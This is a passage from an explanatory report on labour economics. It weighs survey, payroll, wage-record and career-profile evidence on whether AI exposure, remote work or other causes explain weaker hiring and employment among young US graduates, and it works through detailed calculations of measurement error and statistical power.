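Many occupations that are highly exposed to AI can also be done from home. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) argues that remote work makes inexperienced staff harder to train, and therefore less attractive to hire. The paper estimates that remote work accounts for 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

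Their evidence on training comes from software engineers at a large online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Engineers who sat with their teammates received 23.9 per cent more comments on their code. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked apart and most of this advantage disappeared. New and younger engineers lost the most feedback. The firm also hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed, and more after they reopened.

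However, senior engineers wrote less code when they had juniors nearby to help. The results make the explanation plausible, but they come from one company and one occupation, so they cannot show how much remote work affected hiring nationally.

For the national estimate, Emanuel and colleagues used the CPS to compare graduates aged 18 to 28 with older graduates, dividing occupations by whether people can do the work from home. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) reports that in occupations that suit remote work, the unemployment rate rose by almost one percentage point among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older graduates. In other occupations, young graduates' unemployment relative to that of older graduates rose in 2020 but soon returned to its earlier level.

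The 64 per cent is a rough calculation from these changes. For example, if 45 per cent of young graduates are in occupations that suit remote work, and remote work raised the unemployment rate in those occupations by 0.9 percentage points, it would raise the rate for all young graduates by about 0.4 points. If that rate rose by 0.63 points, remote work would account for 64 per cent of the rise.

Under this reasoning, anything that harmed young graduates in those occupations more than older ones counts as an effect of remote work. Cutbacks at technology companies are an obvious alternative explanation, because software jobs suit remote work. AI is another, but Emanuel and colleagues found that the gap between young and older graduates remained after they controlled for occupations' exposure to AI. The gap had also appeared before generative AI spread.

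Their comparison ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the use of reasoning models or agents at work. In Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), Harrington accepted that the situation could change over the next few years. The estimate also uses the occupation of each person's last job, so it omits graduates who have never worked.

Dominski and colleagues tested whether remote work could explain their result. Since October 2022, the CPS has asked people whether they worked from home in the reference week and for how many hours. The researchers added these answers to their regression for workers under 30.

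| Held constant | Change in workers under 30, in log points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No measure of remote work | −8.2 | 1.9 |
| Change in the share working from home | −7.6 | 2.0 |
| Initial share working from home | −5.7 | 2.7 |
| Both | −4.7 | 2.8 |
| Remote hours | −4.4 | 2.7 |

Holding the change in remote work constant makes little difference to the estimate, but holding its initial level constant reduces the estimate by about a third, and including both measures reduces it by more than two-fifths. The last two estimates in the table are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, partly because remote work and AI exposure are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. Dominski and colleagues note that Lambert and Schindler, using other data, found that the estimated effect of AI fell to about zero once they held remote work constant.

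These tests only partly answer Emanuel and colleagues, who studied unemployment among graduates. Dominski and colleagues looked at the number of young workers and found the clearest losses among those without degrees. Their comparison also begins in 2023, when remote work was already common, so it leaves out any effect remote work had on hiring between 2020 and 2022. Remote work could have raised young graduates' unemployment in those years, and AI could later have reduced clerical jobs for young people without degrees.

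## Tracking moves into and out of work

The number of young people in an occupation can fall because fewer join or because more leave. If employers hire fewer beginners but dismiss nobody, the first sign is a lower rate of entry from study or joblessness. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, 4 per cent leave each month, and employers hire 40 newcomers a month to replace them. If employers then cut hiring to 30 a month, hiring falls by a quarter immediately, but the number of young workers falls by only 1 per cent in the first month and about 10 per cent over a year. Unemployment may not rise at all if the people employers turn away find other work.

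Two studies by Federal Reserve researchers measured these moves in the CPS. Both found weaker hiring in work exposed to AI and little sign of extra layoffs, but neither looked at recent graduates separately or established that AI was the cause.

### How job finding affects unemployment

The separation rate is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month, and the job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who find work. If both rates stay constant, unemployment settles at the level where as many people lose jobs as find them. With s for the separation rate, f for the job-finding rate and u for the unemployment rate:

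s × (1 − u) = f × u, so u = s / (s + f)

Suppose 1.5 per cent of employed graduates lose their jobs each month and 25 per cent of unemployed graduates find one. The unemployment rate settles at 1.5 / 26.5, or 5.7 per cent. If employers become more reluctant to hire and the job-finding rate drops to 20 per cent, unemployment rises to 1.5 / 21.5, or 7.0 per cent, even though graduates are no more likely to lose their jobs. The job-loss rate would have to rise by a quarter to have the same effect.

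When job finding falls, about half of the resulting rise in the unemployment rate happens within three months. One summer's rate would therefore show only part of the effect of a fall that began in June.

The formula also leaves out people outside the labour force, which matters for new graduates because many go straight from university into a job. Suppose 100 people graduate and 60 have a job waiting. If employers make only 50 offers to the next year's 100 graduates, 10 more start without work, even if the separation and job-finding rates are unchanged. Researchers therefore also need to measure entry from outside the labour force.

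### Linking one month's answers to the next

Researchers measure these moves by linking a person's answers from one month to the next. IPUMS CPS's *Linking and the CPS* describes an identifier that stays the same through all eight interviews, and a stricter one that also requires the same sex and race and a plausible change in age. Because of the survey's rotation, researchers can link at most three-quarters of the sample to the following month.

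Ruth, the invented graduate from the first section, would supply three links between June and September. In the last link, she goes from employed to outside the labour force, which looks like dropping out of work even though she was about to start a better job. The survey never records the new job because she moves out before her parents' address returns to the sample.

Moving is a common reason for losing a link. *Attrition Bias in Economic Relationships Estimated with Matched CPS Files* (2001) studied the resulting bias using the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a similar government survey that, unlike the CPS, tries to follow people who move. Suppose 25 of 100 unemployed graduates find work, 10 of them by moving to another city. The true job-finding rate is 25 per cent. A researcher who drops the movers gets 15 out of 90, or 17 per cent, and one who assumes the movers found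 no work gets 15 per cent. If 25 again found work the next year but only 5 of them moved, the second researcher's estimate would rise from 15 to 20 per cent even though the true rate had not changed.

Weights can only partly correct for this. IPUMS CPS provides weights that make the linked sample resemble everyone eligible for a link on the characteristics used in the survey's ordinary weights, such as age and sex. But a graduate who has moved for a job may be the same age and sex as one who is still at home looking for work.

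*A Holistic Approach to Validating Current Population Survey Panel Data* (2023) warns that some links join two different people. The standard identifier belongs to a numbered line on the household's list of residents. *Matching monthly CPS surveys to create a panel dataset*, a discussion on an IPUMS forum, explains that a new resident can take over the line of someone who has left. Checking age, sex and race catches many of these errors, but it would miss one if a 23-year-old woman moved out of a shared flat and another 23-year-old woman of the same race took her room.

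Errors in recorded employment status distort flows more than they distort the unemployment rate. Suppose 1,000 people are employed and 60 are unemployed, and 15 of the unemployed find work by the next month. If interviewers wrongly record 10 of the employed as unemployed in the first month but record them correctly in the second, those 10 also appear to have found jobs. The measured job-finding rate is then 25 out of 70, or 36 per cent, instead of 15 out of 60, or 25 per cent. *CPS Reinterview Survey*, another IPUMS forum discussion, cites a 1985 study by Abowd and Zellner showing that such errors can be substantial and can distort measured flows.

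An occupation code can also change when the job has not, perhaps because a parent describes the same work differently. In Meng and Chen's linked records for 2022, 5.5 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI appeared to move to a less exposed occupation each month. About 2 per cent of workers of all ages change employer in a month. Young people change jobs more often, but some of the 5.5 per cent probably stayed in the same job.

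All these errors are especially likely for new graduates. They often move to take a job, their parents may answer the survey for them, and they take internships and short-term work that are easy to misclassify.

The survey also records very few recent graduates moving from unemployment into work. The sample has about 1,000 recent graduates in the labour force each month. If 7 per cent are unemployed, three-quarters of those can be linked to the next month's survey, and a quarter of the linked graduates find work, the survey records about 13 graduates finding jobs. The links from June to July and from July to August would together record about 26. With so few, the job-finding rate would have to fall from 25 to about 10 per cent between two summers to be reliably detected, even before allowing for weighting and clustering. Researchers therefore use larger groups and longer periods.

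### Entry from outside the labour force

*Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, January 2026) compares people aged 20 to 24 with people aged 25 to 55. Atkinson and Yamco used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores to divide occupations into three groups with about equal employment in 2024. They averaged every figure over 12 months to reduce noise.

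The employment share of young workers in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Young workers in these occupations were no more likely than before to go from employment into unemployment, so layoffs do not explain the fall. Unemployed people became less likely to find jobs in all six combinations of age and exposure, and the trend for young people entering the most exposed work was much the same as the others.

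The difference appeared among people entering the labour force. Atkinson and Yamco measured the share who found work in each group of occupations in their first month, instead of becoming unemployed. For young people, this rate held steady only in the least exposed occupations. In the most exposed third, it fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023. This measure suits new graduates better than an unemployment rate by occupation because it classifies people by the job they enter, and so includes those who have never worked.

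But the rate can also fall because more people are looking for work. Suppose 100 young people enter the labour force and 15 go straight into exposed jobs. If 125 enter the next year and employers again hire 15, the rate drops from 15 to 12 per cent. The Economic Policy Institute found that more young graduates had joined the labour force, so this may explain part of the decline.

Atkinson and Yamco do not give standard errors. If the linked records contain about 250 young entrants a month, the change between two separate 12-month averages would have a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, so a 3-point fall would be statistically significant. However, measuring from a peak exaggerates a fall, because chance has often pushed the rate up in the peak month. The age group also includes students taking part-time jobs and many people without degrees. The most exposed third covers customer service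 and the supervision of shop staff as well as typical graduate work.

Meng and Chen report that Anthropic's economists also found weakness in entry from outside employment. Their own estimates neither confirm nor contradict that finding. Meng and Chen compared moves that began between January and October 2022 with moves that began between July 2025 and August 2026, leaving out the two links that could not be made because October 2025 data are missing. The table shows changes for people aged 22 to 25 relative to people aged 30 to 49. "Exposed" means the most exposed fifth of occupations.

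| Monthly move | Rate in 2022 | Relative change, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an exposed job to unemployment | 1.10% | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| From an exposed job to outside the labour force | 3.85% | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| From an exposed job to a less exposed one | 5.54% | +0.89 | 0.63 |
| From not working to an exposed job | 2.65% | +0.03 | 0.40 |
| From a less exposed job to an exposed one | 1.59% | −0.09 | 0.20 |

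None of the changes is statistically significant. Entry from not working rose by 1 per cent relative to its 2022 rate, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 28 per cent to a rise of 31 per cent. This test can reliably detect only a fall in entry of about two-fifths or more. A much smaller fall could explain the relative decline of about 12 per cent in young workers' employment that Meng and Chen reported. If the share of workers leaving stays the same, a lasting 12 per cent cut in all entry eventually reduces employment by 12 per cent.

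### Job finding where employers want AI skills

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board studied workers of all ages, using data up to May 2026. They combined the exposure score of each worker's occupation with a measure of AI adoption in the worker's industry, based on the share of online job advertisements that mention AI or machine learning skills. They divided workers into four groups, according to whether each measure was above or below its 2025 average. About a quarter of the labour force is above average on both, including software developers, accountants and lawyers. Hospital nurses are above average on exposure but below average on adoption.

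Ahn and Carollo also ask whether there were fewer vacancies for each person looking for work. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which employers report their vacancies, gives openings by industry but not by occupation. Ahn and Carollo therefore split each industry's openings among occupations according to each occupation's share of the industry's online job advertisements. If an industry has 100,000 openings and 20 per cent of its advertisements are for accountants, they assign 20,000 openings to accountants. They then divide each occupational group's openings by an estimate of the number of unemployed people seeking that kind of work.

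Since late 2022, job finding and the share of workers changing employer each month have both declined more among workers with high exposure and high adoption than in the other groups. Openings per job-seeker have stayed below their pre-pandemic level for workers with high exposure and high adoption but have largely recovered for workers with low exposure. Ahn and Carollo plot the changes in job finding and job switching without standard errors, but they give standard errors for differences between the groups within 2023 to 2026, after adjusting for age, sex, education and openings per job-seeker. The table gives those differences in percentage points relative to workers who are low on both measures, with standard errors in brackets.

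| Exposure and adoption | Change in unemployment since late 2022, in points | Difference in monthly job finding | Difference in monthly job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high adoption | Just under +1 | −7.7 (0.9) | −0.42 (0.03) |
| High exposure, low adoption | About +0.5 | −2.3 (0.7) | −0.44 (0.02) |
| Low exposure, high adoption | Slight fall | +7.6 (3.6) | +0.06 (0.15) |
| Low exposure, low adoption | +0.4 | – | – |

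The estimate of −7.7 points is a difference between groups, not a fall since ChatGPT appeared, and most of it probably predates generative AI. Highly educated workers have long taken more time to find a suitable job. On average since 2012, 22.9 per cent of unemployed people who were high on both measures found work each month, compared with 28.5 per cent of those low on both, a difference of 5.6 points before any adjustment.

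The standard errors are also likely to be too small. Ahn and Carollo use 43,778 observations and allow for repeated interviews with the same person, but people in the same occupation and industry share the same scores and many of the same shocks. Bertrand and colleagues demonstrated this problem with made-up laws. The regression also counts people with no record in the following month as not having found a job. If educated workers are more likely to move for a new job, this understates how often they find one.

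The results provide little evidence about graduates who have never worked. About 55 per cent of new entrants to the labour force had no occupation on record in any of their interviews, so Ahn and Carollo ran the analysis both without them and after assigning them the exposure scores of similar people who had worked only briefly. Their overall conclusion held either way, but the choice had a large effect on the comparison between the most and least exposed occupations. People without scores accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.7-point rise in the national unemployment rate between November 2022 and May 2026. Including them increased the rise in unemployment in the least exposed occupations from 0.4 to 0.9 points, compared with a rise of 1.4 points in the most exposed.

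Ahn and Carollo put smoothed versions of the job-loss and job-finding rates into the formula for u to estimate the level at which unemployment would settle without the business cycle. That level has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022, and workers high on both measures account for a little over half of the rise. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain. Job finding and job switching recovered somewhat for these workers in early 2026, as AI agents were coming into wide use.

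### Where the two studies agree

| | Atkinson and Yamco | Ahn and Carollo |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Ages 20 to 24 with 25 to 55, by exposure | All ages, by exposure and adoption |
| Data up to | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| Losing a job | No rise among young workers in exposed occupations | Little difference in trend between groups |
| Unemployed people finding work | Similar recent falls across groups | Larger fall with high exposure and adoption |
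| Direct entry from outside the labour force | Larger fall in more exposed occupations | Not in the main analysis |
| Changing employer | Not studied | Larger fall with high exposure and adoption |

Both studies therefore point to slower hiring rather than more layoffs. Because they use the same survey and the same exposure scores, their agreement is weaker support than two independent datasets would provide. Their results for unemployed people also differ. One possible reason is that Ahn and Carollo classify these people mainly by their last job, while Atkinson and Yamco avoid using that job to measure exposure.

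Eckhardt and Goldschlag linked workers' survey answers a year apart and found that those in the occupations most exposed to AI were the least likely to have left the labour force, with little change since 2022. Their measure starts with people who already had a job, so it would miss graduates who never got one.

### Other reasons for slower hiring

Ahn and Carollo argue that the general slowdown in hiring cannot explain their results, because unemployment in less exposed occupations normally reacts more to a weak economy. Atkinson and Yamco say that the fall in young people's entry does not look like past business cycles. But this slowdown may have been unusual for reasons other than AI. For example, the technology companies that cut back in 2022 employ many of the workers whom Ahn and Carollo class as high on both measures. Atkinson and Yamco also warn that something else associated with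 exposure, such as education, could be responsible.

Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. Brookings cites a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI. The study also found that the decline began in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month of the year. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in advertisements at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. They counted junior and senior posts together, so a firm that replaced junior posts with senior ones would show no change.

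Remote work could also slow the hiring of beginners, as Emanuel and colleagues argued. Ahn and Carollo tested this by adding a variable for whether people worked from home, and found that AI exposure and adoption were still associated with slower job finding. The test is weak because only people who have found a job can report working from home in it.

Entry can also fall because more graduates choose to continue studying or to avoid occupations they expect AI to take over. Meng and Chen conclude that, to identify employers' part in the decline, researchers would need employers' records of recruitment and of whether they replaced people who left, linked to how much AI each employer was using beforehand.

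## Checking the survey against payroll and administrative records

The payroll company ADP holds monthly records on millions of workers, enough to follow young people in occupations where the CPS reaches only a few dozen. In these records, employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen a lot relative to that of other workers. Government employment records show a similar pattern by industry and by field of study. Both results are consistent with Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise in graduate unemployment, because graduates who miss out on an exposed job may find other work, study or stop looking.

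### Young workers in ADP's records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP client firms that had employee records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This balanced panel contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. ADP assigns each job title to an occupation, and the researchers divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

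Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

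Payroll records also show when each worker joins or leaves a firm, which the CPS can only partly reconstruct by linking interviews. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed fifth, so the employment gap between the two came from weaker hiring. Job losses were greatest in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it for assistance.

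The researchers describe these patterns as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Their main difficulty is education. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. It uses a smaller panel of firms with records since January 2018.

| Held constant | Difference in growth, in points | Standard error |
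|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Scope for remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimate, which is then no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have harmed young people in graduate occupations. But AI may be especially good at work that relies on what universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

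The 19 per cent figure may also be a poor guide to graduates, because the study measures education by occupation, not by worker. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, but there was little difference between more and less exposed occupations. The difference was clearer where fewer than 30 per cent have degrees. Dominski and colleagues also found the clearest losses among young people without degrees.

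About 30 per cent of the records lack a job title, so the researchers filled in many of the gaps from the same worker's records in other months. With this correction, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth was 12 per cent below its November 2022 level, compared with 8 per cent without it. The pattern across occupations was similar either way.

Estimates that compare occupations within the same firm are less robust. In the study's August 2025 version, they showed a statistically significant fall of 11.7 log points in the most exposed fifth. Applying the same method to the revised data gives a fall of 5.3 log points, which is not significant. In their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

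### The same comparison in national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis in the CPS but published only charts, with no single estimate of the gap. The charts are very noisy because the samples are small. Each month the CPS includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and between 30 and 63 customer service representatives of that age. Even in a simple random sample, a count of 35 has a standard error of about 6, or 17 per cent. Estimated employment in these occupations often changes by 20 per cent or more from one month to the next. The closest CPS figure is Meng and Chen's relative decline of about 12 per cent, though they used a different comparison.

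The researchers used the American Community Survey, a much larger Census Bureau survey whose data come out once a year, for a numerical check. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew by 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −5.5 to +1.1. The equivalent difference in ADP's data was −13.2 points, far outside that interval. Limiting the survey to full-time employees changed its estimate only to −1.9 points, so ADP's exclusion of part-time workers does not explain the gap between the two sources.

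The two sources agree in some industries and contradict each other in others:

| Sector | Gap in the American Community Survey, in points | Gap in ADP's panel, in points | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −21.3 | −23.1 | 22% | 34% |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 | 24% | 16% |

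ADP's panel has too many young workers in the sector with the largest gap, but this explains little of the discrepancy. Weighting ADP's gaps in all five sectors by the national shares reduces the average gap only from about 13 points to 11. The larger problem is that the two sources disagree within education, health and public administration. Nationally, young people's employment in that sector rose by 13 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and fell by 12 per cent in the least exposed fifth. At ADP's clients, it rose by 7 per cent in the most exposed fifth and by 15 per cent in the least exposed.

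The Census Bureau revised the population estimates behind the survey's 2024 weights and advised users to compare percentages rather than totals across years. When the researchers counted respondents without weights, the national gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still much smaller than the gap in ADP's payroll data.

The balanced panel also includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP, and few of them have under ten employees. Total employment in the panel grew by 6.3 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate. If young analysts moved from large established firms to start-ups, the panel would show a loss even though national employment had not changed. The national comparison ends in 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths in ADP's data has since widened to about 20 points, and the comparison cannot show whether the same happened elsewhere.

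### Employers' wage records

Employers file wage records with state agencies, and these records cover more than one payroll company's clients. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker used Census Bureau tables compiled from such records to study workers aged 22 to 24. The study divides combinations of industry and state into fifths by AI exposure. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by a statistically adjusted 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable.

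The main cause was a fall in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms employed fewer young people. For example, a firm with 100 young workers that hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40 per cent. If its young workforce shrinks to 88 and it hires 35 a year, the rate is again about 40 per cent, although the firm is hiring five fewer people.

These records cover far more jobs than the CPS, so researchers can use them to detect changes within small industries and states. But they do not include occupation, so a bank's young cashiers and young analysts get the same exposure score. Many firms in an exposed industry may also not use AI. *AI Exposure and Adoption Among U.S. Firms*, another Census Bureau working paper, tested 14 exposure measures and found that exposure explains only a modest share of the differences in adoption between firms.

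Meng and Chen found similar declines around two earlier recessions, which is another reason for caution. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden fall in hiring.

### Graduates by field of study

In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) studied new graduates directly and compared them by college major, which the monthly CPS does not record. They used the American Community Survey to find which occupations each major's graduates entered before large language models became widely available, then scored the major by the average AI exposure of those occupations. If 60 per cent of a major's graduates became programmers, with an exposure of 0.8, and the rest became teachers, with an exposure of 0.4, the major's score would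 be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64. Because the score uses the earlier mix of occupations, it does not change if later graduates cannot find programming jobs.

They then followed graduates' jobs and earnings in the Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data, which the Census Bureau produces with universities and state agencies. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the September 2026 version, outcomes for the most exposed majors began to diverge as soon as ChatGPT appeared. In the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, similar to the loss from graduating into a large recession. The effects were smaller among people who had been out of university longer.

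About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the sectors that employ these graduates. The rest came from a shift towards lower-paying sectors such as restaurants and retail. The unemployment rate does not capture either change.

The data do not cover every university. In August, the Census Bureau (2026) announced an expansion to 1,117 institutions, which together account for about 40 per cent of US graduates. Wage records do not show whether a graduate without earnings is looking for work, studying or self-employed. Cutbacks in particular industries could also hurt graduates in the majors most exposed to AI. If the most exposed tenth includes computer science, for instance, cutbacks at technology companies may have caused some of the fall.

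If the most exposed tenth of majors produced a tenth of all graduates, and no other major was affected, the 5-point fall among their graduates would lower the share of all new graduates with jobs by half a point. The CPS could not reliably detect a change that small.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each occupation, state and month, they calculated "unemployment risk" by dividing the number of benefit claimants who had worked in the occupation by the number of people employed in it. Benefit records count all claimants, while the CPS surveys a sample and has no data for October 2025.

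Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. Risk is usually lower in exposed occupations than in others, but in some quarters of 2023 to 2025 the difference had disappeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. The researchers estimated a large additional effect for the period after ChatGPT's release, but it was no longer significant when they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently.

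This is good evidence against blaming ChatGPT for the rise in early 2022. However, claims were unusually low at that time after the pandemic, so part of the rise may have been a return to normal. It is much weaker evidence about new graduates, many of whom cannot claim unemployment benefits. Beech cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that, in some years, most unemployed people did not apply for them. If AI leads firms to hire fewer beginners without laying off existing staff, claims could stay flat while graduates struggle to find work.

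Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the 10 per cent most exposed to AI with its share of all newly started jobs. If a class took 20 per cent of all the jobs but only 18 per cent of the most exposed ones, it was under-represented by 10 per cent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. But they were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, so the problem was not specific to work exposed to AI.

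Unlike the monthly CPS, career profiles record what people studied and when they started their first job. But they miss people who have no profile, and this study excludes graduates who found no job within three years. The job data end in December 2024, before reasoning models and agents spread.

Following some graduating classes for longer than others can also distort the results. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered jobs exposed to AI appeared to have searched longer for work than their classmates, the reverse of the earlier pattern. This reversal disappeared when the researchers followed every class for the same length of time.

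ADP's data also show changes before ChatGPT's release. From 2018–19 to mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed. They had lost this gain by November 2022, and then fell to about 17 points below their relative level in 2018–19. The end of a pandemic boom could explain the first decline, but it would not by itself explain the second.

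The gap is also hard to explain by interest rates, because it kept widening after they peaked. Adjusting for them made almost no difference to ADP's estimates, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their measure of sensitivity to interest rates may not suit office work. Mahoney and colleagues point out that, in an earlier version of the ADP study with additional controls, the fall in employment among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. AI was more capable and more widely used by then, so it is a more plausible cause of a fall in 2024 than of one in 2022.

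The evidence on remote work differs between datasets. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and their estimate for AI faded once they held remote work constant. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a lower share of young people among new hires, but remote work did not.

### Why jobs can disappear without unemployment rising

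Employment and unemployment can move differently even within the CPS. Mahoney and colleagues updated Eckhardt and Goldschlag's comparison of workers of all ages. They report that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

The table lists possible outcomes for a graduate whom a firm in ADP's panel would have hired as a full-time analyst if it had not cut its hiring. In every case, the panel has one fewer young analyst.

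| What the graduate does instead | Benefit claims | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes an analyst at a new firm | None | Employed in an exposed occupation |
| Works part-time in a café | None | Employed in a less exposed occupation |
| Starts a full-time master's course | None | Usually outside the labour force |
| Looks for work | Often ineligible | Unemployed |
| Wants a job but does not search | None | Outside the labour force |

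Only the graduate who looks for work raises the unemployment rate directly. The first graduate would not even reduce employment in exposed occupations nationally.

Payroll and wage records also count jobs, while the CPS counts people. Someone with two part-time jobs appears twice in wage records and once in the CPS. This matters little for ADP's panel, where fewer than 0.1 per cent of workers have full-time jobs at more than one firm.

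### Converting missing jobs into unemployment

A rough conversion from missing jobs to unemployment requires three numbers:

rise in unemployment rate = share in exposed jobs × proportion of those jobs missing × proportion of affected people who become unemployed

Suppose that, without AI, 1,000 young graduates in the labour force would have included 400 in exposed jobs, 530 in other jobs and 70 unemployed. If 19 per cent of the exposed jobs are missing, 76 graduates are affected. If a quarter of them become unemployed and the rest find other work, the number of unemployed graduates rises from 70 to 89, and the unemployment rate rises from 7.0 to 8.9 per cent. If 19 of the other 57 left the labour force instead of finding work, the rate would be 9.1 per cent, because the labour force would shrink to 981.

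The 1.9-point rise is just large enough to detect reliably in a comparison with the average of four earlier summers, which requires 1.8 points, but too small for a comparison with one summer, which requires 2.3 points. The next table varies the assumptions, and its last column gives the chance of a significant result in the four-summer comparison if AI had no effect in the earlier summers.

| Share in exposed jobs | Exposed jobs missing | Proportion who become unemployed | Rise in unemployment | Chance of detection |
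|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% (ADP) | One in four | 1.9 points | 84% |
| 60% | 19% (ADP) | One in four | 2.9 points | 99% |
| 40% | 19% (ADP) | One in two | 3.8 points | Over 99% |
| 40% | 19% (ADP) | One in ten | 0.8 points | 22% |
| 40% | 12% (Tucker) | One in four | 1.2 points | 47% |
| 40% | 9% (ADP, adjusted for education) | One in four | 0.9 points | 29% |
| 40% | 2% (American Community Survey, to 2024) | One in four | 0.2 points | 6% |

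The 40 per cent share may be too low. The Economic Policy Institute found that young graduates are more likely to have exposed jobs than the workforce as a whole. In ADP's panel, 57 per cent of all workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022, although exposed jobs make up a larger share of the panel than of national employment.

Other problems make the 1.9-point estimate too high. The 19 per cent is a relative gap for all young workers in one payroll sample, and multiplying it by the number of exposed jobs treats it as the proportion of graduates' jobs lost nationally. Even within the sample, the relative gap can exceed the actual loss. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and 10 move from the first group to the second. The exposed group now has 90 workers and the other group 110. Exposed employment is 18 per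 cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, but it has fallen by only 10 per cent and nobody is unemployed.

Something similar may have happened at ADP's clients. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the panel fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses in more exposed ones.

Suppose 52 of the 1,000 graduates lose out on exposed jobs, and that 39 of them take less exposed jobs while 13 become unemployed. Employment in exposed jobs falls by 13 per cent, from 400 to 348, and other employment rises by 7 per cent, from 530 to 569. Exposed employment again falls by 19 per cent relative to other employment, but unemployment rises by only 1.3 points. The original estimate of 1.9 points would be right if the graduates who found other work did so outside the panel, for example in part-time jobs or at small firms.

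An effect that grows gradually is also harder to detect. Suppose the payroll gap was zero in summer 2022, 5, 10 and 15 per cent in the next three summers, and 19 per cent in summer 2026. The gap averaged 7.5 per cent over the first four summers, so comparing 2026 with them would capture only the remaining 11.5 points. Under the original assumptions, a gap of that size would raise unemployment by about 1.2 points, which the CPS would miss more than half the time. Comparing 2026 with 2022 alone would capture the full 1.9-point rise in unemployment. That comparison would be noisier, but it would detect the rise about two-thirds of the time.

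Measured graduate unemployment rose by 1.0 percentage point between those two summers, with an approximate interval from −0.6 to +2.6. That range includes both a rise of 1.9 points and no rise. If 7.6 per cent of graduates had lost out on exposed jobs and nothing else had affected unemployment since 2022, the upper limit would imply that at most about a third of those who lost out had become unemployed.

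None of these studies measures that proportion. Researchers would need to follow individual graduates across employers, occupations and spells without work to measure it. Beech notes that a growing number of states are adding details such as job titles and hours to their wage records, which would show whether graduates had taken part-time or less exposed jobs. Researchers would still need a survey to find out whether graduates without jobs were looking for work.
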